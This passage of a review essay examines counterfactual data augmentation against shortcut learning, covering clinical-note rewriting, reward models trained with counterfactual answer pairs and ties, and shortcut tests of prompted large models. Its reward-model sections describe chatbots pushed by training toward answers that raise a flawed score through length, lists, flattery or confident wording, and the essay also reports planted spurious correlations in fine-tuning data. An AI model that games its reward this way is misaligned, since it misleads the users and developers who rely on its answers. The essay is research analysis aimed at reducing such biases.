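| Dr Adams | 490 | 10 |
| Dr Baker | 10 | 490 |

Reweighting gives each note this weight:

weight = *P*(diagnosis) × *P*(caregiver) / *P*(diagnosis and caregiver)

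The common combinations get a weight of 0.25/0.49, or about 0.51, and the rare ones get 0.25/0.01, or 25. This weighting makes caregiver and diagnosis unrelated, but the 20 notes with rare combinations carry half of the total weight. An odd note among them counts as much as 49 notes with common combinations. The average squared weight is about 12.8, so by a standard rule of thumb, the 1,000 weighted notes provide about as much information as 78 notes from a balanced collection.

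If someone could instead add an accurate version of each note as the other doctor would have written it, there would be 2,000 notes, 500 in each cell. The notes would still describe only 1,000 patients, but the model would learn from all of them equally.

Feder and colleagues compare upper bounds on the error of the two methods. Both bounds have a term for sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of notes. For reweighting, that term also grows with the strength of the link between caregiver and diagnosis. (The printed formula for this strength inverts the ratio, giving 1.9 in the example instead of 12.8.) The bound for rewriting has an extra term for the difference between generated and real notes, which more data doesn't remove if the generator stays the same. So rewriting should do better when there are few notes and the link is strong, but if the rewrites are poor,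 reweighting should do better once there are enough notes.

Their simulation of eight artificial caregivers behaves this way. The test data have no link between caregiver and label. With 600 training examples and a strong link in the training data, augmentation beat reweighting even when the edits moved the style features only about 20% of the way to another caregiver's style. With a large enough training set, reweighting did better than augmentation with those edits. The bad simulated edits changed the style too little but left the robust features intact, whereas a bad edit to a real note may also change the medical facts.

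The advantage also depends on where the generator learns the style. In the example, only 10 notes show how Dr Adams writes about patients without pneumonia. Matching on diagnosis uses the same 10 notes as reweighting, so rewriting helps only if those notes, or the language model's general knowledge, are enough to capture the style.

### Notes from other hospitals

For the clinical experiments, Feder and colleagues trained on MIMIC-III, a collection of over 2 million notes by about 3,500 healthcare professionals, and tested on notes from elsewhere. The base model was PubMedBERT, a BERT model pretrained on biomedical abstracts. The main task was identifying medical conditions, and the counterfactual notes raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8. Reweighting and several invariance penalties helped less. Results were similar on a second task, dividing notes into sections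 without using their headings.

The gain was smaller on a third task, finding private details that remain after names, dates and other identifiers have gone. These are the percentages, averaged over five runs:

| Training | MIMIC-III, F1 | Outside notes, precision | Outside notes, recall | Outside notes, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 79.3 | 53.3 | 90.1 | 66.9 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 56.8 | 91.4 | 70.0 |
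| Reweighting and invariance penalty | 79.8 | 56.2 | 91.5 | 69.6 |
| Generated notes, no matching | 80.4 | 52.9 | 89.6 | 66.5 |
| Counterfactual notes | 79.7 | 59.8 | 90.2 | 71.9 |

Training on the counterfactual notes gave an F1 score 1.9 points higher than reweighting did on notes from outside MIMIC-III. Training on notes generated without matching gave the best result on MIMIC-III but the worst outside it, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

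None of these tests deliberately removed or reversed the link between caregiver and label. The outside notes have different authors, so whatever the model learned about individual styles is probably useless there. But the patients, vocabulary and record-keeping differ too, so the results can't show how much of the improvement comes from relying less on style.

The semi-synthetic experiment has a link that Feder and colleagues created themselves. They used restaurant reviews, with a good or bad overall rating as the label, and selected them so that mentioning the food had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating. GPT-4 then rewrote reviews using matched examples that differed in whether they mentioned food. The classifier was logistic regression on word counts, with these accuracies:

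| Training | Original dataset | With the added link |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 85 | 64 |
| Reweighting | 84 | 68 |
| Rewrites based on random reviews | 80 | 62 |
| Rewrites based on reviews with matching ratings | 84 | 70 |
| Counterfactual rewrites | 84 | 75 |

The baseline's fall from 85% to 64% implies that the link was much weaker or reversed in the test reviews. Counterfactual rewrites recovered 11 of the lost points, and rewrites that matched the ratings without targeting food recovered 6. Feder and colleagues write that this simpler matching "doesn't improve model performance", but that is true only of the original dataset. The comparison also favours the counterfactual method because it added 2,537 rewrites, while the other two methods added about 1,000 each.

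Mentioning food is less purely a shortcut than a caregiver's writing style, because what a reviewer writes about the food is relevant to the overall rating. Removing the food from a review may remove part of the reason for its label.

### When the generator guesses

All of this assumes that the generator produces the right counterfactuals. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, show that plausible edits may not be enough. Their example again involves predicting whether a product review is helpful, which depends only on its content. The reviewer's opinion of the product is irrelevant, but it affects the tone, and 10% of reviewers are sarcastic:

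| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward (90%) | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic (10%) | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

Half of the reviewers like the product, so positive-toned reviews by straightforward fans make up 45% of all reviews, and those by sarcastic critics make up 5%. The odds are therefore nine to one that the writer of a positive-toned review liked the product. A generator that always picks the most likely explanation would rewrite such a review in a negative tone. It would never produce the neutral version that a sarcastic critic would have written if they had liked the product. A classifier trained on these edits learns to treat positive and negative tones alike, but it could still treat a neutral tone differently.

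The failure in this example occurs only if the training data have no neutral reviews with that content. This could easily happen in a small dataset, since only 5% of reviews are neutral. If the data do include such reviews, the generator can identify them as coming from sarcastic fans and will rewrite them in a positive tone, which supplies the missing connection.

The numerical example in their proof doesn't have this problem. The input is *X* = *Z* + 2*U*, where the irrelevant attribute *Z* is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the background factor *U* is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. There are four possible inputs:

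| Input | Likeliest explanation | Edit based on it | Other explanation | Edit based on that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | *Z* = −1, *U* = −1 | −1 | None | – |
| −1 | *Z* = 1, *U* = −1 | −3 | *Z* = −1, *U* = 0 | 1 |
| 1 | *Z* = −1, *U* = 1 | 3 | *Z* = 1, *U* = 0 | −1 |
| 3 | *Z* = 1, *U* = 1 | 1 | None | – |

The edits based on the most likely explanation connect −3 with −1, and 1 with 3. They never connect a negative input with a positive one, so a model can give one answer for negative inputs and another for positive ones. But when *U* is 0, changing *Z* alone moves the input from −1 to 1, so an invariant model would have to give the same answer for both. More data won't help, because the generator always uses the most likely explanation.

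To avoid this, a generator has to cover every reasonably likely explanation. Mouli and colleagues suggest sampling the context in proportion to its probability given the text, or giving human editors several contexts to work from. For an input of 1, a generator that samples would use the less likely explanation a third of the time and produce the missing edit to −1. Sampling requires a good estimate of how likely each explanation is, which the text alone may not provide.

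The objection applies less directly to the clinical method because hospital records identify the caregiver. The generator may still have to guess at other things, such as whether a note is short because the doctor is terse or because the case is simple, and a single rewrite can reflect only one of these explanations. The proof shows only that invariance isn't guaranteed, and Mouli and colleagues don't measure how often such guesses harm a real classifier.

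### Keeping the medical facts

Language models may also omit facts they should preserve. Feder and colleagues show an invented discharge summary and GPT-4's rewrite of it in another doctor's style. The original describes a 58-year-old man with a history of hypertension and a chest X-ray showing fluid in both lungs. The rewrite describes "a middle-aged man" with a fever and cough, and leaves out the hypertension and the X-ray findings. Feder and colleagues treat the missing detail as a difference in style. But if the classifier's task were to detect hypertension, the new note would have the wrong label.

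Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, try to prevent such losses. A small biomedical model marks the medical terms in a note, and a general language model then rewrites the note with instructions to preserve them. Suppose the language model would normally corrupt a share *p* of the critical facts. If the small model finds a share *r* of them, and the language model still corrupts a share *e* of those it was told to keep, the expected corruption rate is:

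*re* + (1 − *r*)*p*

With *p* = 20%, *r* = 80% and *e* = 5%, corruption falls from 20% to 8%. The formula assumes that the facts the small model misses are no more fragile than the rest, and it doesn't cover facts that the language model invents.

Cho and colleagues report fewer lost and invented facts than with Feder and colleagues' style prompt, and better predictions on tasks such as hospital readmission. The prediction data come from MIMIC-III, so better accuracy there is weaker evidence about notes from a new hospital. Cho and colleagues' sample rewrite keeps most of the original's structure, with changes such as "fever" to "pyrexia". This makes the facts safer but leaves much of the style that the edit was supposed to change.

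### Knowing the shortcut in advance

Unlike a label-flipping editor, a developer who uses this method has to know the misleading attribute beforehand and have a record of it for each training example. Rewriting notes in different doctors' styles does nothing about a shortcut that nobody listed, such as a form that staff use only for suspected pneumonia.

Medicine is a favourable case because records usually include the author and the institution. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) studies notes from two institutions. The notes differ in language and in how often they document drug abuse, so a classifier can use the source to predict the label.

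Once the attribute is recorded, a developer may not need generated text. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for simulating changes in the link between source and label, reports that removing this link from the training data remains a strong baseline. If the data contain enough examples of every combination of source and label, resampling can remove the link without the risk of inventing or losing a symptom. Rewriting is most justified when some combinations are rare, but the generator then also has the fewest examples to learn from.

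## Reward models: counterfactual pairs of answers

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers. To build one, developers show people a question with two answers, ask which is better, and train a language model to give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

*P*(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

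A lead of 1 point in score corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 2 points to an 88% chance. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores.

### Shortcuts in the score

People tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models learn to reward length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, bold text and the number of paragraphs as other possible cues. Flattery and confident wording also raise scores. The correlation between a cue and people's choices can be fairly weak. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that in a sample of the widely used Skywork preference data, when only one of two answers contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time.

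Like negation in NLI, length bears on the label without determining it. A complete answer often needs more words, so removing the correlation between length and reward can also remove useful information. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) balanced preference data by length. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), this removed the correlation on one of its datasets, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On another dataset the correlation hardly changed.

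A shortcut does more damage in a reward model than in a classifier, because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever raises the score. The standard objective rewards high scores and penalises the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its original probability times e^(score/*β*), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are lists, and the reward model gives lists 1 extra point for the same content. The share of lists rises to 65% with *β* = 0.5 and to 97% with *β* = 0.2. On a fixed set of test pairs, the same extra point would change which answer scores higher only when the two scores were otherwise within a point of each other.

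### Upgrading and degrading one quality at a time

Editing clinical notes to make a model ignore the writer's style requires a record of who wrote each note, but nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in chatbot answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the qualities that should matter. Its method, Crome, uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify five such qualities from a question and its two answers. For a request for a table of two potential causes of global warming, these were accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness, in decreasing order of importance.

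Gemini then rewrites the rejected answer to improve one quality, or the preferred answer to worsen one, while changing as little else as possible. The rejected table on global warming leaves out the fact that greenhouse gases trap heat, so a rewrite to improve accuracy could add it. In the training data, each improved answer ranks above its original, and each worsened answer ranks below.

The list includes format and conciseness, even though formatting and length are among the best-known shortcuts. Including format makes sense when a user has asked for a table, and it avoids a blanket rule against formatting. But it also makes the method depend on Gemini's judgement. If Gemini overrates a neat layout, the reward model will probably learn to do the same.

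### Why the method needs ties

These pairs can contain shortcuts too. Making an answer more complete usually makes it longer. Suppose every upgrade adds one unit of quality and 40 words, and the upgraded answer is always preferred. A reward model can then fit the pairs perfectly by giving a point either for each unit of quality or for every 40 words. The SNLI revisions had a similar problem, since workers who needed a contradiction often added a negation.

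To separate the two explanations, Srivastava and colleagues pair the same answers with an unrelated question and label the result a tie. Two versions of the global-warming table might appear under a question about baking bread. Neither version helps the user, but one is still 40 words longer, so a reward model that scores by length now makes an error. For a score difference *d*, the training loss on a tie is:

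−½ [log σ(*d*) + log σ(−*d*)], where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*d*)

The loss is lowest when the scores are equal, at 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. (The full objective in the paper has an extra minus sign in front of this term, which would push the scores apart, but the text makes the intention clear.)

What a reward model learns from irrelevant answers may not carry over to relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues write that training on the ties teaches a model to reward bullet points "only if the content of the answer is relevant to the query". A large network could learn this rule and still reward bullet points in every relevant answer. A linear model couldn't learn it, because it gives bullet points the same weight whatever the question.

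Their mathematical analysis doesn't settle this, because it assumes that editing a quality leaves every shortcut unchanged and so excludes the case that makes ties necessary.

They also created ties under the original question by rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred one in quality while keeping the rejected answer's style. This version did best on reworded inputs, while the version with ties under unrelated questions did best on the ordinary benchmark. All the versions with ties beat the version without them.

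*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses ties in direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. If the model separates two tied answers by a margin *m*, the correction is proportional to tanh(*m*/2). A tie with a margin of 2 therefore produces a correction about 15 times as strong as one with a margin of 0.1, and a tie with a margin of zero produces none. The correction can even go in the wrong direction, because training adjusts the model's other weights at the same time.

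In their experiments, choosing ties by margin, or by an estimate of their effect that takes more computation, reduced reliance on shortcuts about as much as random selection did but needed fewer ties. This supports Crome's existing filter, which keeps a tie only if an ordinary reward model gives one of the answers more than a 70% chance of being preferred.

### Ordinary benchmarks and reworded inputs

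Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, and the edits and ties brought the total to about 3.5 times that number. They compared Crome with a plain reward model trained on the original pairs and with RRM, an earlier method that adds a similar amount of data by mixing in answers to other questions. Crome and RRM therefore used roughly the same amount of data, but no baseline was trained on additional ordinary preference pairs.

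They tested on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, on the general benchmark RewardBench, and on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench items in ways that should mostly preserve their meaning. The alterations include paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and the phrase "and true is true" from the NLI Stress Tests. The results below are for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, in percent correct. A pairwise model reads both answers together and picks one, while a scoring model rates each separately:

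| Reward model | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, plain | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |
| Scoring, plain | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| Scoring, RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Scoring, Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

Accuracy on the training source was about half a point lower than the plain model's. On reWordBench, Crome's pairwise model gained 12.7 points, but much of that gain came from higher accuracy on the unaltered items too. Rewording lowered the plain pairwise model's accuracy by about 21 points, RRM's by 18 and Crome's by 15. The scoring models lost 18, 18 and 16 points respectively. These differences are approximate because some alterations apply only to code, maths or safety questions. Still, reWordBench is an unaligned test, since Crome's training never included such alterations,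 and Crome did best on it with both types of model.

Crome's gains over RRM on RewardBench are uneven. In six comparisons, covering three base models and both types of reward model, Crome always scored higher on safety, by 6 to 12 points, but on the harder chat questions it scored higher in three and lower in three. Benchmark labels can also contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) found that in the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted which answer was preferred. A reward model could therefore improve its score on such questions by favouring refusals.

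Some of the improvement also seems to come from Gemini's knowledge. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, chose the qualities and wrote the edits, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues fairly take the remaining lead as a sign that the method works without the strongest model, but the choice of model evidently matters a lot.

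### Picking the best of several answers

A reward model can also improve a chatbot without further training, by choosing the best of *N* answers. Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write the answers, let each reward model choose, and asked GPT-4 to compare the choices:

| Answers to choose from | Crome's choice wins | Plain model's choice wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% |
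| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% |

They argue that larger values of *N* bring out rare shortcuts, which Crome resists better. But at every value of *N*, Crome wins about two thirds of the comparisons that aren't ties. Its lead grows as *N* increases because there are fewer ties. The table is therefore good evidence that Crome chooses better answers, but little evidence about rare shortcuts.

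Choosing from more answers made the chatbot less safe on harmful requests with either reward model. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 32.8% at *N* = 2 to 42.1% at *N* = 32 with the plain model. It rose less with Crome, from 32.2% to 39.4%. The chatbot refused about 6% of harmless requests with either model at *N* = 32, so it's unlikely that Crome simply gives refusals higher scores.

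### Adding a bias to the losing answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues, an independent group, instead chose five biases in advance: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. To measure each one, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the bias, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids confusing the bias with other traces of GPT-4o's style. For each bias, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, the four reward models they tested disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

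For training, they took pairs in which neither answer had the bias, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The preferred answer stayed the same and still won. They fine-tuned the four reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per bias, with some ordinary examples added for lists and jargon. These are the average changes in percentage points:

| Bias | Preference for the biased answer | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
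|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. The vagueness result also depends on the researchers' judgement, because they labelled those pairs themselves instead of hiring people.

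The design explains why the bias on lists could get worse. The biased answer loses in every new pair, so a model trained on them learns that lists are bad rather than irrelevant. In 1,000 ordinary pairs where only one answer has a list, that answer wins 655. Adding 310 pairs in which it loses would balance the two outcomes, and adding more would make a list a sign of a bad answer. The reward models already favoured lists about as much as people did, so any training against lists was likely to overcorrect. Pairs labelled as ties avoid this problem because they penalise a preference in either direction.

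Both groups found that counterfactual pairs can change a reward model's preferences with little loss of ordinary accuracy. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiments, average RewardBench scores stayed almost the same, and fell by about 0.9% when they trained on length, jargon and vagueness together. But they tested each model only on biases it had been trained on, using the same kind of rewriting prompts as in training. These aligned tests don't show whether a model trained against jargon would still favor flattering answers.

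### Biases outside the training data

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test and a size-matched baseline. The researchers trained a language model to describe what a reward model rewards, and checked its descriptions by adding or removing each behaviour and rescoring the answers. From 50 pairs they identified six likely biases, including biases towards padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details and adding precise-sounding uncertainty. They then had GPT-4o add these features to rejected answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done.

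Each cell gives accuracy before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on ordinary preferences, and after fine-tuning on the same number of counterfactual pairs:

| Test | FsfairX | RM-Mistral | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench, overall | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 |
| – broken reasoning | 77.1 / 77.1 / 81.4 | 77.9 / 79.3 / 84.3 | 77.9 / 77.9 / 77.9 |
| – off-topic answers | 53.5 / 69.5 / 73.0 | 47.4 / 69.5 / 74.3 | 69.0 / 74.8 / 74.8 |
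| – style | 74.6 / 79.8 / 78.8 | 72.0 / 75.7 / 75.1 | 80.3 / 79.8 / 79.8 |
| JudgeBench (ordinary accuracy) | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

Training on ordinary preferences alone accounts for 60–70% of the overall gain on RewardHackBench, which is a reason to be cautious about studies without this baseline. The counterfactual pairs add 2 to 3 points for FsfairX and RM-Mistral and almost nothing for Skywork, which started out the strongest of the three.

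The benefit wasn't limited to the edited features. FsfairX and RM-Mistral beat the baseline by 4 to 5 points on broken reasoning, which wasn't among the six biases. On style, which seems closest to the training edits, none of the three models beat the baseline. Perhaps the pairs mainly taught the reward models to give more weight to content, since the preferred answer was always better in content. JudgeBench accuracy changed by less than 2 points in either direction.

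### Training a chatbot against the corrected score

Benchmarks of fixed answers can't show how training against the new score will change a chatbot's behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues found harmful side effects from a simpler correction, subtracting points for length, when they trained a small Llama chatbot against a Skywork reward model. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels. A length penalty can encourage overconfidence because hedging makes answers longer and confident answers tend to get higher scores from reward models.

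They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In their proof, the same corrected reward model helps one starting chatbot and harms another.

Counterfactual pairs have done well in the few training experiments so far. According to Lamparth and colleagues' review of 30 methods, a later version of the Crome paper reports a win rate of 59.9% for a chatbot trained with Crome, compared with 52.4% for one trained with the plain reward model, on a test that adjusts for length. Kim and colleagues, who used counterfactual pairs to counter length bias, raised the win rate on a similar test from 19.0% to 37.2%. But each result comes from a single chatbot. The Crome experiments tracked only answer length and refusals as side effects, and Kim and colleagues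 didn't measure changes in biases other than length. None of the evaluations of the 30 methods measured the trained chatbot's confidence, which changed when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

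## Large general-purpose models on tests that break shortcuts

Most experiments on CAD fine-tune a model with a few hundred million parameters on one dataset. Developers now have far larger models, and they often describe the task in a prompt instead of fine-tuning. A prompted model may have learned shortcuts in its earlier training, but it hasn't then gone through thousands of updates on a dataset like SNLI. Fine-tuning a large model on flawed data brings back the original problem of learning the dataset's shortcuts, so prompted and fine-tuned large models need separate evidence.

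### Learning from a few exceptions

Pretraining was already reducing these failures in 2020, and Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tried to find out why. They fine-tuned models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. They also used Quora Question Pairs, where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Quora pairs that use the same words are usually paraphrases. The challenge set PAWS breaks that shortcut with pairs like "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" These are the accuracies, averaged over five runs:

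| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Larger models and more pretraining text helped a lot on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. Tu and colleagues argue that pretrained models learn more from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut, rather than working out unfamiliar patterns for themselves. Among MultiNLI's 393,000 pairs, they count 727 such examples, in which the hypothesis reuses only words from the premise but doesn't follow from it.

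To test this, they ranked the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed them from the top down. Once 6.4% were gone, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, while removing the same number of random pairs did not lower their scores. If the percentage refers to the whole training set, about 25,000 pairs were removed, so most of these had only partial overlap. The models were probably learning from the partial-overlap pairs too.

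The scores on different parts of HANS are also consistent with this. In about 85% of the 727 exceptions, the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words, and RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on the part of HANS with hypotheses of this kind. It scored 70.0% where the hypothesis is a complete clause from the premise and 63.9% where it is an unbroken sequence of words from the premise.

Models need more examples to learn PAWS than HANS. Models trained directly on each challenge set quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but only about 90% on PAWS after nearly 12,000 pairs. The Quora data has fewer than 250 exceptions to the shortcut, but they affect accuracy on PAWS. Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT's PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%, and removing 228 exceptions from the Quora data lowered it to 38.2%.

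At MultiNLI's rate, a sample of 8,300 pairs would contain only about 15 exceptions to the overlap shortcut, which helps to explain why Huang and colleagues' RoBERTa models scored below 3% on HANS. CAD can supply exceptions, and a better pretrained model should need fewer of them. But they have to be exceptions to the shortcut being tested, and the human NLI edits rarely rearranged words.

Exceptions to a shortcut also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth. Short training may therefore partly explain some of the early failures on HANS.

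### Prompted models on the old challenge sets

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, ran one of the first broad tests of shortcuts in prompted models. They gave eight models ordinary MultiNLI pairs, HANS pairs, and MultiNLI pairs with a phrase such as "and green is not red" added to the hypothesis. The table shows the accuracies of four models with no examples in the prompt. In the HANS rows, the first figure is for entailments and the second for non-entailments:

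| Test | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro | Llama-2 13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 85.6 | 76.2 | 54.3 | 49.4 |
| HANS, same words | 96.7 / 100.0 | 81.3 / 97.7 | 99.0 / 42.2 | 53.9 / 96.2 |
| HANS, unbroken sequence | 95.8 / 73.5 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 99.7 / 6.0 | 57.9 / 73.9 |
| HANS, complete clause | 96.7 / 80.0 | 77.9 / 47.2 | 95.9 / 0.8 | 48.8 / 75.9 |
| Negation added | 54.3 | 53.1 | 54.6 | 38.1 |

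GPT-4 shows no sign of the simplest overlap shortcut, but it made more mistakes on non-entailments when the hypothesis was an intact piece of the premise, for example "The student waited" after "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited". Llama-2 almost always followed the shortcut on such clauses. Mistral made the opposite error, rejecting many true entailments, so a poor HANS score doesn't always mean a model relies on overlap.

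Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. The evidence comes mainly from the Llama models and is uneven. With no examples in the prompt, Llama-2's accuracy on misleading clauses was 25.4% at 7 billion parameters, 0.8% at 13 billion and 34.9% at 70 billion. With three examples, accuracy fell steadily as size increased, from 33.1% to 1.6%. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score on misleading clauses from 80.0% to 94.0%, but lowered its score on misleading sequences from 73.5% to 61.3%.

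GPT-4's 31-point fall on the negation test is probably less serious than it looks. The added phrases included "and history never change", which isn't a tautology, so some of the labels are doubtful. GPT-4's accuracy also fell to 67.4% when the researchers added five repetitions of phrases like "red is red", which contain no negation. But Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often on the negation test, so negation seems to have had some effect of its own. When they added the same kind of phrase to film reviews, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 2.8 points.

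*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that a later model, GPT-4o, got 82% of HANS and 91% of MultiNLI right without examples. The online workers who took HANS averaged 76%. Min and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT got 52% on HANS and labelled nearly 95% of the pairs as entailments. Scale and general training have therefore greatly reduced the overlap failure, though HANS has been public since 2019 and may be in GPT-4o's training data.

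A higher HANS score can also be misleading. When Min and colleagues added a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MultiNLI. The extra input made the model more likely to reject entailment in general.

In two other 2025 papers, prompted models were sensitive to surface features. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models usually did worse on inference pairs about metaphors after paraphrasing reduced the word overlap within each pair. Pairs with less overlap also tended to be longer, so the lower overlap may not fully explain the drop.

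*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) is closer to a contrast set. It tests six leading models of the time by changing one detail of a coding task, such as a unit, so that the correct program changes. Fewer than half of the models adapted. When the researchers deleted 90% of the prompt, about 85% of the programs still passed the original tests, apparently because the function's name revealed the task. Relying on the name is reasonable when little else is left, but it becomes a shortcut if the model follows the name over a contradictory instruction.

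### Right every time

The best current evidence on consistency comes from a different kind of test, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 simple questions in 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three close variants, for instance with different names or a changed picture. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

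Eighteen models answered every question six times. A question's score is the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct, so a model that gets five of the six right scores one third. The score for a group of four questions is the product of their scores. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure.

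Kelly and colleagues' test requires a model to get every version of a question right, as does consistency on a contrast set. But their variants only have to test the same skill, so they needn't change the answer or leave a shortcut in place. Asking each question more than once also catches random errors, which a contrast set may miss if the model answers each question only once.

Some of the drop is arithmetic. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, an accuracy of 97.8% would give it only a 70% chance of getting 16 answers in a row right. It did better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Errors on different questions in a group were only weakly related. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, scored 80.5% on groups, and would have scored 77.4% if its results on the four questions had been independent. A model that lacked a skill altogether would tend to fail the whole group, so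 Kelly and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to models having the skills but using them unreliably.

Another model classified the wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The most common mistakes were misjudged positions and miscounted objects. In 8% of wrong answers, the tested model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. These errors look more like shortcuts, but the researchers didn't examine the training data or test whether changing it would remove them, so the results don't show that a training shortcut caused any of the mistakes.

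The questions are also unusually hard for models, because the exam includes only originals that at least one of five models got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models' single-try accuracy on the whole exam. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated attempts, so the 86% can't be compared with human performance.

### Shortcuts in the data for large models

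Fine-tuning can give a large model new shortcuts. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted shortcuts in the training data of Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one dataset, only the correct answers contained an irrelevant date. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. The researchers used three training methods, one that trained the models to imitate correct answers and two that trained them to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones.

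Accuracy was often lower with the 90% datasets, but on some maths tasks it stayed the same or rose. Learning from preferences worked better than imitation for maths, but worse for most questions about documents. Larger models may have been more robust, though Shuieh and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive. Their tests used a wider range of questions, but didn't reverse the planted link, for instance by putting dates in the wrong answers. Some datasets also trained models to do the wrong task outright, such as one where every preferred answer was "no answer". The researchers didn't try adding counterfactual examples.

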